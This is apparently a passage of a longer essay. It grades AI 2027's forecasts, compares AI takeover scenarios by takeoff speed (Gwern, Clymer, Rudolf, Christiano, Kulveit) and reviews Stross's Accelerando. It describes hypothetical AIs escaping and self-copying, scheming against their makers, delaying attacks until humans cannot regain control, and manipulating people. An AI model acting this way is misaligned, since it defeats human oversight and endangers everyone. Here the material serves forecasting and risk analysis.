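| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI was at that level in October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months among the top American companies |
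| Agents that do personal errands struggle to find users | Correct |
| In mid-2026, China's best models are about six months behind | About four months on one index, possibly more |
| In mid-2026, China starts merging its AI research | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| In mid-2026, the leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | Probably not |

Even a precise prediction can be hard to grade. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory from the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally showed readers, which contained an error. The scenario was either about right or much too fast, depending on which of the two counts as its prediction.

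In August 2026, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a rough central figure. AI progress may have sped up, but the two overall scores aren't directly comparable because the team also changed what it was measuring. It dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the old predictions about computing power. The team said its biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though it wondered whether it had picked a bad survey.

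Outsiders have checked the predictions too. Enthusiasts run a tracker website that compares the scenario with events, which Apolo (2026), a company blog, treats as the standard reference. The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure hid the most important result, the 17% the team gave itself on *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo replied that this was mostly because the team now thought it had overestimated uplift at the start of the scenario, and that uplift had since grown about as fast as expected. Second Thoughts then corrected its post. Kokotajlo's explanation is fair, but a lower starting point still counts against the forecast, because the scenario depends on uplift reaching a high level by 2027.

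The team's forecasts look better when compared with other people's. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 predicted a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, when the actual figure was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading companies earned. Overestimating benchmark scores was therefore a common mistake, and the team did much better than most on revenue.

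### The claims nobody can grade yet

As of October 2026, every event the scenario dates to 2027 or later is still in the future. That includes the theft of Agent-2, the superhuman programmer in March, the jump in research speed over the summer, the discovery that Agent-4 is working against its makers, the committee's vote and everything in both endings.

The success of *AI 2027*'s early predictions is little evidence that its later ones will come true. The AI Futures Project warned in the scenario itself that its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. After that, AIs begin to speed up their own development, and the team thought progress from the level of a research engineer to better than any human at everything could plausibly go five times slower or faster than in the story. A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI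 2027* as two stories, one in which things carry on normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly leaps ahead.

People who disagree about the second story may expect the same benchmark scores, in which case high scores won't settle their disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, rather than because they expect low scores.

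Uplift would be better evidence, but it's hard to measure. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, while staff surveyed at the AI company Anthropic gave an average estimate of 4 times. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate, and Kokotajlo's guess is 2 times.

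Another weakness of grading by pace is that it assumes events are following the scenario's path and measures only their speed. If the story ran at 75% speed from April 2025, the branch point would move from October 2027 to about August 2028, and a critic would have to wait until then to call it wrong. But some of the misses in the table are differences in direction. In the story, OpenBrain's executives resist slowing down because China is two months behind and no American rival is close. In reality, the American companies were within about two months of each other and China hadn't begun its big push. A real company might feel the same pressure from a competitor in the same city, which an American government could deal with far more easily than a rival in Beijing.

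Claims about alignment are even harder to check. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that the numerical forecasts are scored carefully, but nobody can grade a statement like "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. The two endings are also conditional, since each describes what would follow from a particular committee vote. If no committee ever faces that choice, neither ending can be tested, even if AGI arrives exactly when predicted.

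The intelligence explosion is easier to check. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over programming in March 2027 and is far better than humans at nearly everything by about the end of the year. If a real AI takes over a leading company's programming and the company's research is only slightly faster two years later than it was before, then regardless of how anyone votes, this part of the scenario will have been wrong.

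## Takeovers told in days, years and decades

A story about an intelligence explosion needs people who could still do something about it, and the length of the explosion determines who they can be. If it lasts a weekend, only the people who happen to be at work can respond, whereas parliaments, courts and trade unions can all take part if it lasts thirty years. Writers usually choose the length for technical reasons, such as how long AIs have to wait for experimental results, but in doing so they also settle much of the story's politics.

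In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three speeds. A *fast* takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a *moderate* one lasts months or years, and a *slow* one lasts decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, people may not notice anything before it is over, so the outcome depends on earlier preparations. In a moderate one, they can respond, but mostly with the institutions they already have. A slow takeoff leaves time to train experts, try a policy and replace it if it fails.

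People now use these words more loosely. *AI 2027* goes from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but Lifland called that kind of takeoff fast when he discussed it on AXRP. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that even a "slow" takeoff may take only a few years. Bostrom's scale also measures how quickly AIs become more capable, while many of the stories are about AIs gaining power, which can take longer.

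Speed would matter less if everything sped up together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. But people can't think ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules. For people, a tenfold speed-up in technology is like living at the normal pace of history while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

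### A week

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to help readers imagine a fast takeoff that uses only known kinds of neural network and the known effects of making them larger. The story's headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century", but almost everything happens within about a week, and the headings for the year, decade and century have nothing under them.

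A researcher starts an experiment to satisfy a reviewer and goes out to the bars. By the time he gets to work the next day, the AI he was training has escaped. By Sunday there are too many copies of it for anyone to remove them all.

This speed depends on two assumptions. A crucial ability appears suddenly during a single training run, as a bump too small to stand out in the logs, and the world already has all the computers the AI needs, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build them. In its first week, the AI uses about 1,000 times as much computing as the largest earlier AI project. Computing for the largest projects in the story normally doubles every 18 months, so that increase, about ten doublings, would normally take 15 years.

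In Gwern's story, an international agreement requires companies to report training runs above a certain size. The researcher's run is smaller, which suits him because he has a deadline, and a reportable run would need a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. When a takeover lasts a few days, only rules already in force can help, and regulators chose this reporting threshold with an earlier accident in mind.

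One institution, a government laboratory, does get a warning. It comes from the laboratory's own very powerful AI, which is safe largely because people check its work at every stage. On Monday the AI tells the laboratory's managers to act at once. They don't have the authority to do that, so they rerun the analysis, which they are allowed to do, and the laboratory is out of action before they finish.

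The scene is a joke about bureaucracy and also a serious objection to relying on human checks in a fast takeoff. The story leaves out almost all of politics. There are no elections or court cases, and nobody has to choose between safety and a profitable product, because the danger arrives before there is a product.

### Two years

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a story by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, the fictional company OpenEye uses its AIs to automate its own research, and each model helps build the next. As in *AI 2027*, this can happen in months because the whole process stays inside one company, where no customer or regulator has to approve each step.

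Two years is long enough for staff to run tests and argue about the results, and for a few officials to get involved, but not for much else. The public mostly learns what is happening after the important decisions have been made, and if a policy fails, there is no time to try another. Workers who lose their jobs hardly have time to organise before the machines that replaced them are out of date.

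Writers of scenarios at this speed also have to decide when the AI turns on humanity. In *AI 2027*, AIs become superintelligent in December 2027 but don't do so until 2030. On AXRP, Filan asked why such capable AIs would wait more than two years. Lifland said they have little to lose by waiting. They think humans are extremely unlikely to take back control, and in the meantime they can build robots, factories and power plants until they no longer need people to keep them running. Some writers argue that an AI would hurry because every year of delay puts a few more galaxies out of reach. Lifland thinks that loss is too small a share of the total to matter, though he allowed that an AI might worry about an asteroid or a solar flare.

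He also conceded that the AIs' position is a bit odd, since they are sure they control humans but not yet sure they could manage without them. The team hadn't thought much about the exact date and cared more about the point of no return, which Lifland puts in late 2027. In *AI 2027*, 2028 and 2029 look fairly good for most people, even though that point has already passed.

Gwern's AI also considers waiting. It reckons that if nobody has noticed its escape, staying hidden for years or even decades would make it more likely to succeed. Nobody has noticed, but the AI can't be certain of that, so it hurries. The two stories are consistent, because an AI that fears discovery has a reason to move early, while one that its makers trust can take its time. If that is right, a long peaceful period after superintelligence arrives is only weak evidence that all is well.

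Clymer's AI moves earlier than the ones in *AI 2027*. As Lifland remembered the plot, it strikes when it may still need human help, then cooperates with the countries that agree to work for it. Some governments therefore keep some bargaining power after the disaster, unlike in the *AI 2027* ending where the AIs win.

### Fifteen years

L Rudolf L, who writes the blog *No Set Gauge*, published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* in three parts in early 2025. By late 2026 in his scenario, AIs can build most apps from a short description, and many people in Silicon Valley say that AGI has arrived, but the physical world has barely changed. In 2028 Anthropic has AIs that are superhuman at programming, mathematics and many kinds of AI research. An intelligence explosion begins at roughly this point in *AI 2027*, but Rudolf's scenario has none. Humans still run companies and governments in the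 early 2030s, though they delegate more to AIs each year.

A reader complained that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Rudolf replied that it doesn't. The AIs keep getting smarter, but they still have to run expensive experiments, and by then a lack of intelligence is holding back almost nothing in the wider world, so people don't notice the improvement. In another passage, the AIs are much better at short tasks than at judging which research is worth doing.

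In Rudolf's scenario, robot industry on Mars is on course to cover the planet by 2055. One commenter checked this by starting with one square mile of factories and doubling the area until it reached Mars's 55 million square miles, which takes about 26 doublings. If the factories double once a year, as Rudolf seems to assume, they cover the planet in 26 years. The commenter thought that superintelligent engineers might build machines that spread more like grass or algae, which can double in a week. At that rate, it would take six months. The doubling time, which nobody has measured, can account for the whole difference between a slow story and a fast one.

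Fifteen years gives culture and domestic politics time to matter. Rudolf thinks ordinary people in his scenario are protected largely by how their leaders see themselves. American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders care about the continuity of their civilisation. He compares this to Britain in the 1700s, where, according to one historian, early opposition to slavery came more from Britons' pride in being a free people than from concern for the enslaved. A critic answered that governments would react too slowly and that AI companies with robot armies would push them aside, but Rudolf expects politicians to be quite good at spotting threats to their own power.

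The alignment problem, which drives the plots of Clymer's story and *AI 2027*, nearly disappears from Rudolf's scenario. By 2027, its researchers know how to train an AI to accept later changes to its goals. Commenters noticed that Rudolf had more or less announced this solution and moved on. He needed to, because his story about fifteen years of politics wouldn't work if the AIs were plotting against everyone from the third year.

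### A loss nobody can date

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, has no dates or named characters. It describes a world in which AIs become very good at whatever people can measure. Police forces use them to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first this means reducing crime, but later it means hiding crime and suppressing complaints. Something similar happens in companies and legislatures. People patch the worst problems until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

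Many people have time to respond to this. Christiano expects populist movements for reform, and some countries may slow AI development. But the reformers don't know exactly what to fix, and the countries that slow down fall behind in wealth and military strength. People get richer for much of this time, and educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong. He thinks most people may never agree that the world has gone badly wrong.

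In the second part, some AIs seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them get it. Small failures could alert people to this. But if engineers are good at catching small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to frighten governments before an unrecoverable one.

Christiano's post doesn't say how long its events take, though readers often treat it as a story about decades. He says he would be scared even if they took several years. In a faster takeoff, he says, the basic problems would be the same but would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. A fast version of the story would therefore leave out the police force and the legislature.

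*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power even if no AI seeks it. Governments and companies depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives them a reason to treat people reasonably well, even when nobody votes on it. As AIs take over these roles, that reason weakens. The losses also reinforce each other, because whoever has economic power can shape culture and law, and the new laws can then speed up the replacement of people.

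The pace here depends on how quickly organisations replace people, and competition makes it hard for any one of them to stop. People have time to respond, but they may not want to for years. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the early period probably looks really good for the average person, with better services and lower prices. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that people would end up with nothing, and thought they might keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

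Both works are more general because they leave out a plot, and no single wrong guess can discredit them. The lack of a plot also makes them hard to check. For example, rising living standards and complaints about the government would fit Christiano's account, but they also fit most of modern history.

### How many laws fit

Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to notice a problem and pass a law, and waits to see how each law works before starting the next. It could pass dozens of laws during *Accelerando*, which covers three generations, but far fewer during the shorter stories. The last column repeats the calculation for an emergency law that takes 45 days, the time between the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the signing of the Patriot Act.

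| Time available | A story of about this length | 18-month laws | 45-day laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, up to the point where nobody can remove the AI | 0 | 0 |
| Two years | Clymer's story | 1 | 16 |
| Fifteen years | *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | 10 | 121 |
| Thirty years | A slow loss of influence, with the length chosen for illustration | 20 | 243 |

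An ordinary law takes the legislature about 18 months to pass. In three days, it completes about half a percent of that process. In two years, it can pass the law, but only if it starts within the first six months, when the evidence is weakest. If technology is moving ten times faster than usual, 15 years' worth of change happens before the law passes, so the law may well address the wrong problem.

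The time available to respond also has to be measured to the point of no return, not to the visible disaster. If Congress in *AI 2027* had started on an ordinary law in January 2027, when OpenBrain decided not to release Agent-2, it would have passed the law in about July 2028. That is well before the AIs attack, but more than six months after the point when Lifland thinks a law could no longer have made a difference.

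Emergency laws help a lot in the two-year story, which has time for sixteen of them, but they need an emergency that people recognise. The Patriot Act passed quickly because everyone had seen the attacks. Christiano's scenario has time for 243 emergency laws over thirty years, but that number means little if those years contain no such event, which is possible. Even the 20 ordinary laws need a majority who think something is wrong, and a slow takeover can make the problem harder to see, even though it gives people more chances to correct it.

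*AI 2040* gains time another way, by having governments deliberately slow the schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more weight on acting early, because they think some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion starts. A law already in force doesn't have to be passed within three days, but it does have to cover the right experiments, as the researcher in Gwern's story found.

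### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and *diffusion*, the spread of those products through the economy. Invention can progress very quickly without speeding up diffusion much.

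Their best-known example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric one. The large gains came after they redesigned the building, the production line and the way they managed workers, which took around forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill people. They describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that did well in development but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also expect limits on AI research itself, because an AI learning to drive, run a business or practise law needs real-world experience, which takes time to collect.

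If they are right, the fast stories leave out most of the work. A superhuman AI programmer built in March wouldn't necessarily transform the economy by December, and each step in between gives people a chance to see what is going wrong.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied later in 2025, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that doctors, lawyers and officials were already using chatbots at work with little supervision, without waiting for their institutions. Lifland said on AXRP that he expects people who use advanced AI to be so visibly more productive that everyone around them will feel pressure to use it too. Within months, the leading company might let its AIs make nearly all its strategic decisions, with the government following somewhat later.

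The stronger part of the fast case is that an intelligence explosion needs only one early adopter. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 for AI research on its own computers, so it doesn't have to persuade hospitals to use it. Forty years of factory history are weak evidence about a company built around this one use.

But this reply works better for the takeoff than for the period after it. AIs need factories to run the physical economy, and in *AI 2027* they have 2028 and 2029 to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, but they also think progress will be uneven, with the largest gains in subjects that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller ones where experiments are slow and expensive, as in drug development.

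In a joint statement in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that a strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagree about how soon such an AGI could exist. Someone who thinks it is decades away can still find *AI 2027* quite reasonable as an account of what would happen if it came tomorrow.

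### The spans people still defend

The 2026 measurements of research speed don't settle this. METR found a small speed-up among programmers, while Anthropic's staff reported a much larger one.

Even the low figures wouldn't rule out an explosion later because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse explain, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total work done by AIs grows hundreds of times faster. Suppose that humans do 100 units of research and AIs do 1, and that human work grows 5% a year while AI work grows tenfold (a rate chosen for illustration). The total goes from 101 to 115, then 210, then 1,116. Growth is 14% in the first year, which looks ordinary, and over 400% in the third. This calculation ignores the time spent waiting for experiments, and Rudolf, Narayanan and Kapoor would object to that.

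The evidence gives less support to a takeover in days. In Gwern's story, the crucial ability appears overnight in a minor experiment, without warning. By 2026, AIs had been helping with AI research for some time, and companies and outside groups were trying to measure how much. A sudden jump is still possible, but it would now probably start from systems that people were already watching.

Lifland's own forecast is slower than *AI 2027*, which he helped to write. In the AXRP interview, recorded before *AI 2040* came out, his median for the time from an AI that fully automates programming to superintelligence was two years, about twice as long as in *AI 2027*. He also gave about a one in five chance that it would take more than ten years, so he takes something like Rudolf's pace seriously. Kokotajlo expects everything sooner, but still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of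 2027.

Lifland forecast a two-year takeoff, although his median dates for automated programming and superintelligence, 2032 and 2036, were four years apart. These forecasts can be consistent because delays are lopsided. If two stages each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, the median for each stage is one year. But the chance that both are quick is only 36%, so the median for the pair is 11 years. Subtracting the first stage's median from the pair's would give ten years for the second stage, which usually takes one.

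Lifland finds slow takeoffs plausible but less pressing, because people can do something about them later. That is reasonable if the main danger is an AI that deceives its makers, since a slower takeoff leaves more time for tests. It is less reasonable if Kulveit and his colleagues are right that people would gradually lose the power to act. In Rudolf's scenario, the Chinese Communist Party promises after a power struggle that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese people. One reader thought this wasn't a bad idea, because a promise not to discard people whose work is no longer needed is easier to ask for now than later. The reader thought such promises might matter more in autocracies, where people can't protect themselves by voting, but was also inclined to support a US constitutional amendment offering some further guarantee.

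## Accelerando: a singularity told through three generations

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* spans a century, too long for most characters to live through, so it follows three generations of one family, the Macxes. Christiano handled the same problem by writing about whole societies. The novel begins in the 2010s and continues until superhuman minds have dismantled much of the solar system. Manfred Macx travels around Europe giving away inventions. His daughter Amber grows up to rule a small state near Jupiter. Her son Sirhan lives in a city floating in Saturn's atmosphere, where refugees from the inner planets are planning their escape.

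Stross wrote the first story, "Lobsters", in 1998, while working a stressful job at an internet company. In an extract in Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009), he recalls writing fiction then as a "therapeutic distraction". *Asimov's Science Fiction* published "Lobsters" in June 2001 and the other eight stories by December 2004. Ace Books published all nine as a novel, known in the trade as a *fix-up*, in July 2005. In the acknowledgements, Stross wrote that the book took him five years, a personal record. The stories earned five Hugo nominations, and the novel won a Locus Award in 2006. SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* describes the novel as the fullest attempt so far in science fiction to show what a singularity would do to human life.

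The book has three parts of three stories each: "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". The first part centres on Manfred, the second centres on Amber, and the third reunites the family around Sirhan.

### Getting one family across a century

"Lobsters" is close to an ordinary near-future comedy. A courier hands Manfred a phone, and the caller claims to be a Russian intelligence agency's AI that wants to defect. *Hadron Age SF (42)* (Glenn, 2022) explains that the callers are really *uploads* (minds copied from brains into software) of California spiny lobsters. Manfred finds them work running a space factory, which helps set a legal precedent for the rights of later uploads and AIs.

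The second story, "Troubadour", opens with "Three years later, Manfred is on the run." Since "Lobsters", he has married Pamela, his former fiancée, and left her. Readers have to work this out from the couple's quarrel. Details such as NASA's closure and Manfred's new suitcase, which follows him about, show how the wider world has changed. Later jumps in time are mostly closer to a decade, and the world is stranger after each one.

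Stross puts short news bulletins between the scenes to cover events too large for the family to witness. The first begins "Welcome to the early twenty-first century, human." By the eighth story, the greeting has become "Welcome to the afterglow of the intelligence supernova, little tapeworm." A tapeworm has about a thousand neurons and a person has about a hundred billion, and Stross uses the comparison to explain why nobody on Saturn understands what is happening near the sun. The comparison is much like Vinge's goldfish, except that Stross's bulletins regularly give news to the humans they compare to tapeworms.

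*Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, collects the bulletins, which measure computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Story | When | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| "Lobsters" | 2010s | No total given |
| "Troubadour" | Three years later | New chips add 10^23 MIPS a day, the same as newborn babies |
| "Tourist" | About 2020 | Ten processors per person, doubling in number every 14 months |
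| "Halo" | 2030s | 10^33 MIPS from machines, 10^28 from people |
| "Router" | 2040s | About 1,000 MIPS per gram of the solar system, then 10^42 MIPS in total |
| "Nightfall" | 2050s | No total; a million billion fist-sized computers orbit the sun |
| "Curator" | 2070s | Matter in the inner planets is approaching one bit per atom |
| "Elector" | 2080s | One gram can simulate all of a person's possible experiences in minutes |
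| "Survivor" | Roughly three centuries later | No total given |

The growth rates are surprisingly consistent. In "Tourist", the number of processors doubles every 14 months. If each processor also doubles in speed every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, total computing power doubles about every eight months. In "Halo", Stross gives a doubling time of twenty million seconds, which is just under eight months. Starting from the output in "Troubadour", this rate brings the solar system to about 1 MIPS per gram in eleven years, which matches the bulletin's prediction.

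The starting point is much less believable. It implies that a new chip carries out about 3 × 10^21 instructions a second, thousands of times more than any real chip in 2026. But because growth is exponential, if Stross's starting figure is a million times too high, the threshold arrives only about 13 years late.

*Accelerando* presents much of its economics and law through family quarrels. Pamela recruits for the American tax authority and still wants governments to be the most powerful organisations around. Manfred thinks scarcity is out of date and lives on favours from people he has made rich. He complains that he sends his wife messages through the CIA and "she communicates using the IRS". Her lawyer has to find a way through Manfred's network of more than 16,000 companies, whose directors are all other companies. Then automated lawsuits begin to hit the network every sixteen seconds,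 or 5,400 times a day. Manfred reckons that a week of this would fill every court in the United States. When the lawyer phones Manfred to say that a judge has frozen his assets, he also mentions that Manfred has a daughter.

This divorce would interest far more readers than an essay on whether companies should be able to run without people. In "Halo", Stross similarly uses a custody battle to raise the question of whose law applies in space. The teenage Amber escapes from her mother, Pamela, by becoming the legal property of a company set up for her benefit. Pamela sends an Islamic cleric after her to challenge the arrangement, and Amber responds by founding her own state.

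Copying carries the characters across the story's longest gaps. In "Router", Amber and dozens of other people travel to an object three light years away as uploads in a computer the size of a Coke can. Another Amber stays near Jupiter: "Whether she still sometimes thinks of her relativistic twin, nobody can tell." This Amber has a son, Sirhan, with the cleric. When the traveller comes home, she meets her other self's son and doesn't recognise the solar system, so other characters have a good reason to explain everything to her.

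Superhuman minds near the sun reconstruct dead historical people from their writings and their descendants' genes, then send them to Saturn. A leaflet for new arrivals warns them that their memories are fake and that "this is the first time you have ever been alive". It tells anyone who suspects they are a fictional character to contact the city at once, and says that arrivals can't inherit property from the people they were modeled on.

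Manfred's robot cat, Aineko, appears throughout the book. In "Lobsters", he plugs it in to charge. Three years later it is "more cat than robot, these days" and guards him while he sleeps. In "Survivor", set centuries later, it tells a frightened child "I won't hurt you" (Stross, 2005) and washes behind a leg. Stross explains in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003) that the name began as a pun on Aibo, Sony's robot dog. People in the book change bodies and meet other versions of themselves, so a familiar pet is reassuring, but Stross later said that readers shouldn't have trusted it.

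### How the family helped to destroy its home

In "Lobsters", Manfred argues that the solar system is wasted because almost none of it thinks. He wants to turn the Moon and Mars into *computronium*, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working," he says in the speech, which *morning computer making the moon compute* reprints. A generation later, Amber starts an automated factory that spreads across Jupiter's moons.

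By the 2040s, growth in computing has nearly stopped because almost all the remaining matter is buried inside planets. So a group of energy companies dismantles Mercury, and Venus, Mars and the Moon follow. Computers made from this matter form shells around the sun, each running on sunlight, a structure called a *Matrioshka brain* after the Russian nesting dolls.

Companies change too. In "Troubadour", Manfred tries to use his network to allocate resources without a market, a problem that defeated communist planners. By the 2050s, companies are self-aware and compete with people for resources. By the 2070s, better methods of allocation, known as *Economics 2.0*, have made capitalism obsolete. A person can take part in it only after "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Refugees on Saturn still use money, which they call Economics 1.0, and get free food, housing and monster trucks. They are richer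 than anyone in history but poor compared with their neighbours. Their laws ban limited liability companies, and the entry for the ban includes the note "see: singularity".

The humans call the minds around the sun the *Vile Offspring*. "Offspring" is partly literal, since some of these minds descend from uploaded people. The Offspring are dangerous even if they don't hate anyone, because they want more matter, including Earth's. The unfinished shells already block so much sunlight that plants on Earth are dying. Saturn is safer for now, but not permanently, because taking it apart would need far more time and energy.

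The Macxes end up as refugees because the process they helped to start no longer depends on them. Manfred wants to end scarcity and Amber wants to get away from her mother, and neither chooses to have the Earth dismantled. The bulletins contain nothing like the committee vote in *AI 2027*. The novel is closer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people lose power through changes that each looked reasonable.

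### What readers follow and what they miss

The family makes the speed of change easy to grasp. Manfred has to absorb huge amounts of news every day to keep up. Amber has had implants since childhood, and they feel as natural to her as her lungs. By the age of six she speaks nine languages, most of them meant for machines, and her mother takes her to the school psychiatrist. Parents whose children understand phones better than they do can follow this without knowing what a MIPS is. The family members, like the reader, are trying to work out what is going on. A July 2011 Fourmilab review notes that even people with artificially boosted minds come to see events only dimly and from a distance.

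But the novel follows one family, so it covers many major events only briefly. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan takes up part of one bulletin. In "Nightfall", Stross mentions that there will probably be a war between uploads and people with bodies. In "Curator", the solar system has about eleven billion people, some of them not exactly alive. A decade later it has either six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether copies and simulations count as people. By the lower count, about five billion people have disappeared, and the bulletin doesn't explain how many died and how many became something it doesn't count. A novel set entirely in that decade could hardly treat their disappearance as only a question of who counts as a person.

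The jumps in time also skip the moments when someone might have stopped the dismantling of the solar system. Manfred is having a beer in a bar when he proposes taking the Moon apart. By the time energy companies are breaking up Mercury, it's too late to do much. Governments or courts presumably had a chance to forbid it in between, but the family's story explains little about why they didn't.

Several readers had trouble with the later stories. *A Brief Review of Charles Stross's Accelerando* (2006) calls the book a favourite, but also one the reviewer can "hardly wade through long enough to get to the ending". The blog Bayesian Investor (2005) calls it a collection of loosely related anecdotes. A common complaint is that the early stories are the strongest. Kirkus disagreed in part and found the mix of ideas even more exhilarating as a novel than in separate stories. DD-B, in *Book Note*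 (2005), liked all the stories and minded the ending less than others did.

The complaint seems right, and the fix-up form only partly explains why. Readers can compare the early stories with real life, which they can't do with Economics 2.0. The blogger lethargic_man pointed out that most of the technology in "Lobsters" already existed in some early form in 1999. In "Tourist", a thief steals Manfred's glasses, and without their software he can hardly function. In the Hacker News discussion *Accelerando (2005)* (eamag, 2026), one reader compared the glasses to today's AI agents and Manfred's helplessness to people losing skills they hand over to AI.

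The characters also have less to do as the book goes on. Manfred can find jobs for lobsters and Amber can found a state, but by "Elector" the refugees are mainly arguing about how far and how fast to run. The Stone City (2005), another blog, adds that the first few stories draw heavily on Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book of forecasts organised by decade. Stross therefore had more help with the early stories, which readers prefer.

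### How hopeful the ending is

In "Survivor", humans have settled around a *brown dwarf*, an object too small to shine like a star. They live in families and tribes, and the narrator remarks, "Their grandparents would recognize them, mostly." The LessWrong post treats *Accelerando* as a fairly hopeful account of a world in which many powers develop AI at once, defensive technology keeps any of them from winning, and nobody builds a friendly superintelligence to protect everyone. According to the post, this is about as well as such a world could plausibly go, and even that is too optimistic.

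The doubt is about why the superhuman minds leave the brown dwarf alone. As a commenter recalled the novel's explanation, minds in the Matrioshka brain think so fast that leaving even briefly would mean missing vast numbers of economic changes, and by the time a probe reached another star, nobody would have any use for what it found. The post's writer replied that it takes only one group willing to leave, as the Puritans left England. The commenter didn't believe the explanation either, arguing that a mind that cares only about the next moment can still value a contract it can sell in the next moment. That contract can depend on a later one, and so on until the probe arrives. Even very impatient minds would then have a reason to claim distant matter, so the humans of "Survivor" would be safe only until someone noticed them.

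Stross replied to the post with a much darker account. He wrote that most of humanity is dead by the eighth story, though this happens in the background. In his account, the narrator is Aineko, a superintelligence that looks like a pet because this makes people easier to manipulate, and the "survivors" in the last story are simulations Aineko runs for its own purposes. Commenting as cstross on Hacker News in May 2026, he wrote that humanity is extinct by the end of the book and that nobody should call it techno-optimistic.

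The published text gives him some support. In "Troubadour", Manfred suspects that something outside them both drove him and Pamela apart, and Aineko is on the pillow beside him at night. If Aineko is the narrator, the cheerful tone of the bulletins becomes suspicious too. But these clues are easy to miss without the author's explanation twenty years later. The admirer who read the book closely enough to post a long selection from it on LessWrong hadn't noticed or didn't remember them.

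The hopeful reading is tempting because the reader always follows a Macx who has survived. When one is lost, there is usually another copy. People without copies, spaceships or a superintelligent cat appear mostly as numbers in the bulletins. A randomly chosen family would probably not have survived past the seventh or eighth story.

### What Stross came to think of the singularity

When the novel came out, Stross took its technology seriously. In an interview that Glenn quotes, he said people could take mature nanotechnology for granted by the late twenty-first century and saw no real practical obstacle to connecting brains to computers.

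In his 2011 essay "Three arguments against the singularity", quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, Stross complains about emails from readers of *Accelerando* who assumed he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". (Extropians were technological optimists who hoped to overcome death and other human limits.) Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) reports his forecast that there would be neither a hard takeoff nor a slow one. Instead, increasingly attentive machines would respond to people's needs.

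His argument about AI, reposted in CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*, is that people will want machines that treat their users' needs as their own. Such a machine, he argues, would have no separate self to serve, so it would not try to make itself superintelligent. This is a reasonable objection to stories about ambitious machines. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where AIs start an intelligence explosion because a company asks them to do its research, which even an entirely obedient machine could do.

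Stross thought uploading was not obviously impossible but would cause enormous religious arguments. In a follow-up essay, he traced ideas about the singularity to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker. *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a LessWrong post about the essay, suggests that this is guilt by association, since geometers don't have to be vegetarians just because Pythagoras was one. The objection is fair if Stross meant the history to show that the forecasts are false, but the history could still help explain why people find them attractive.

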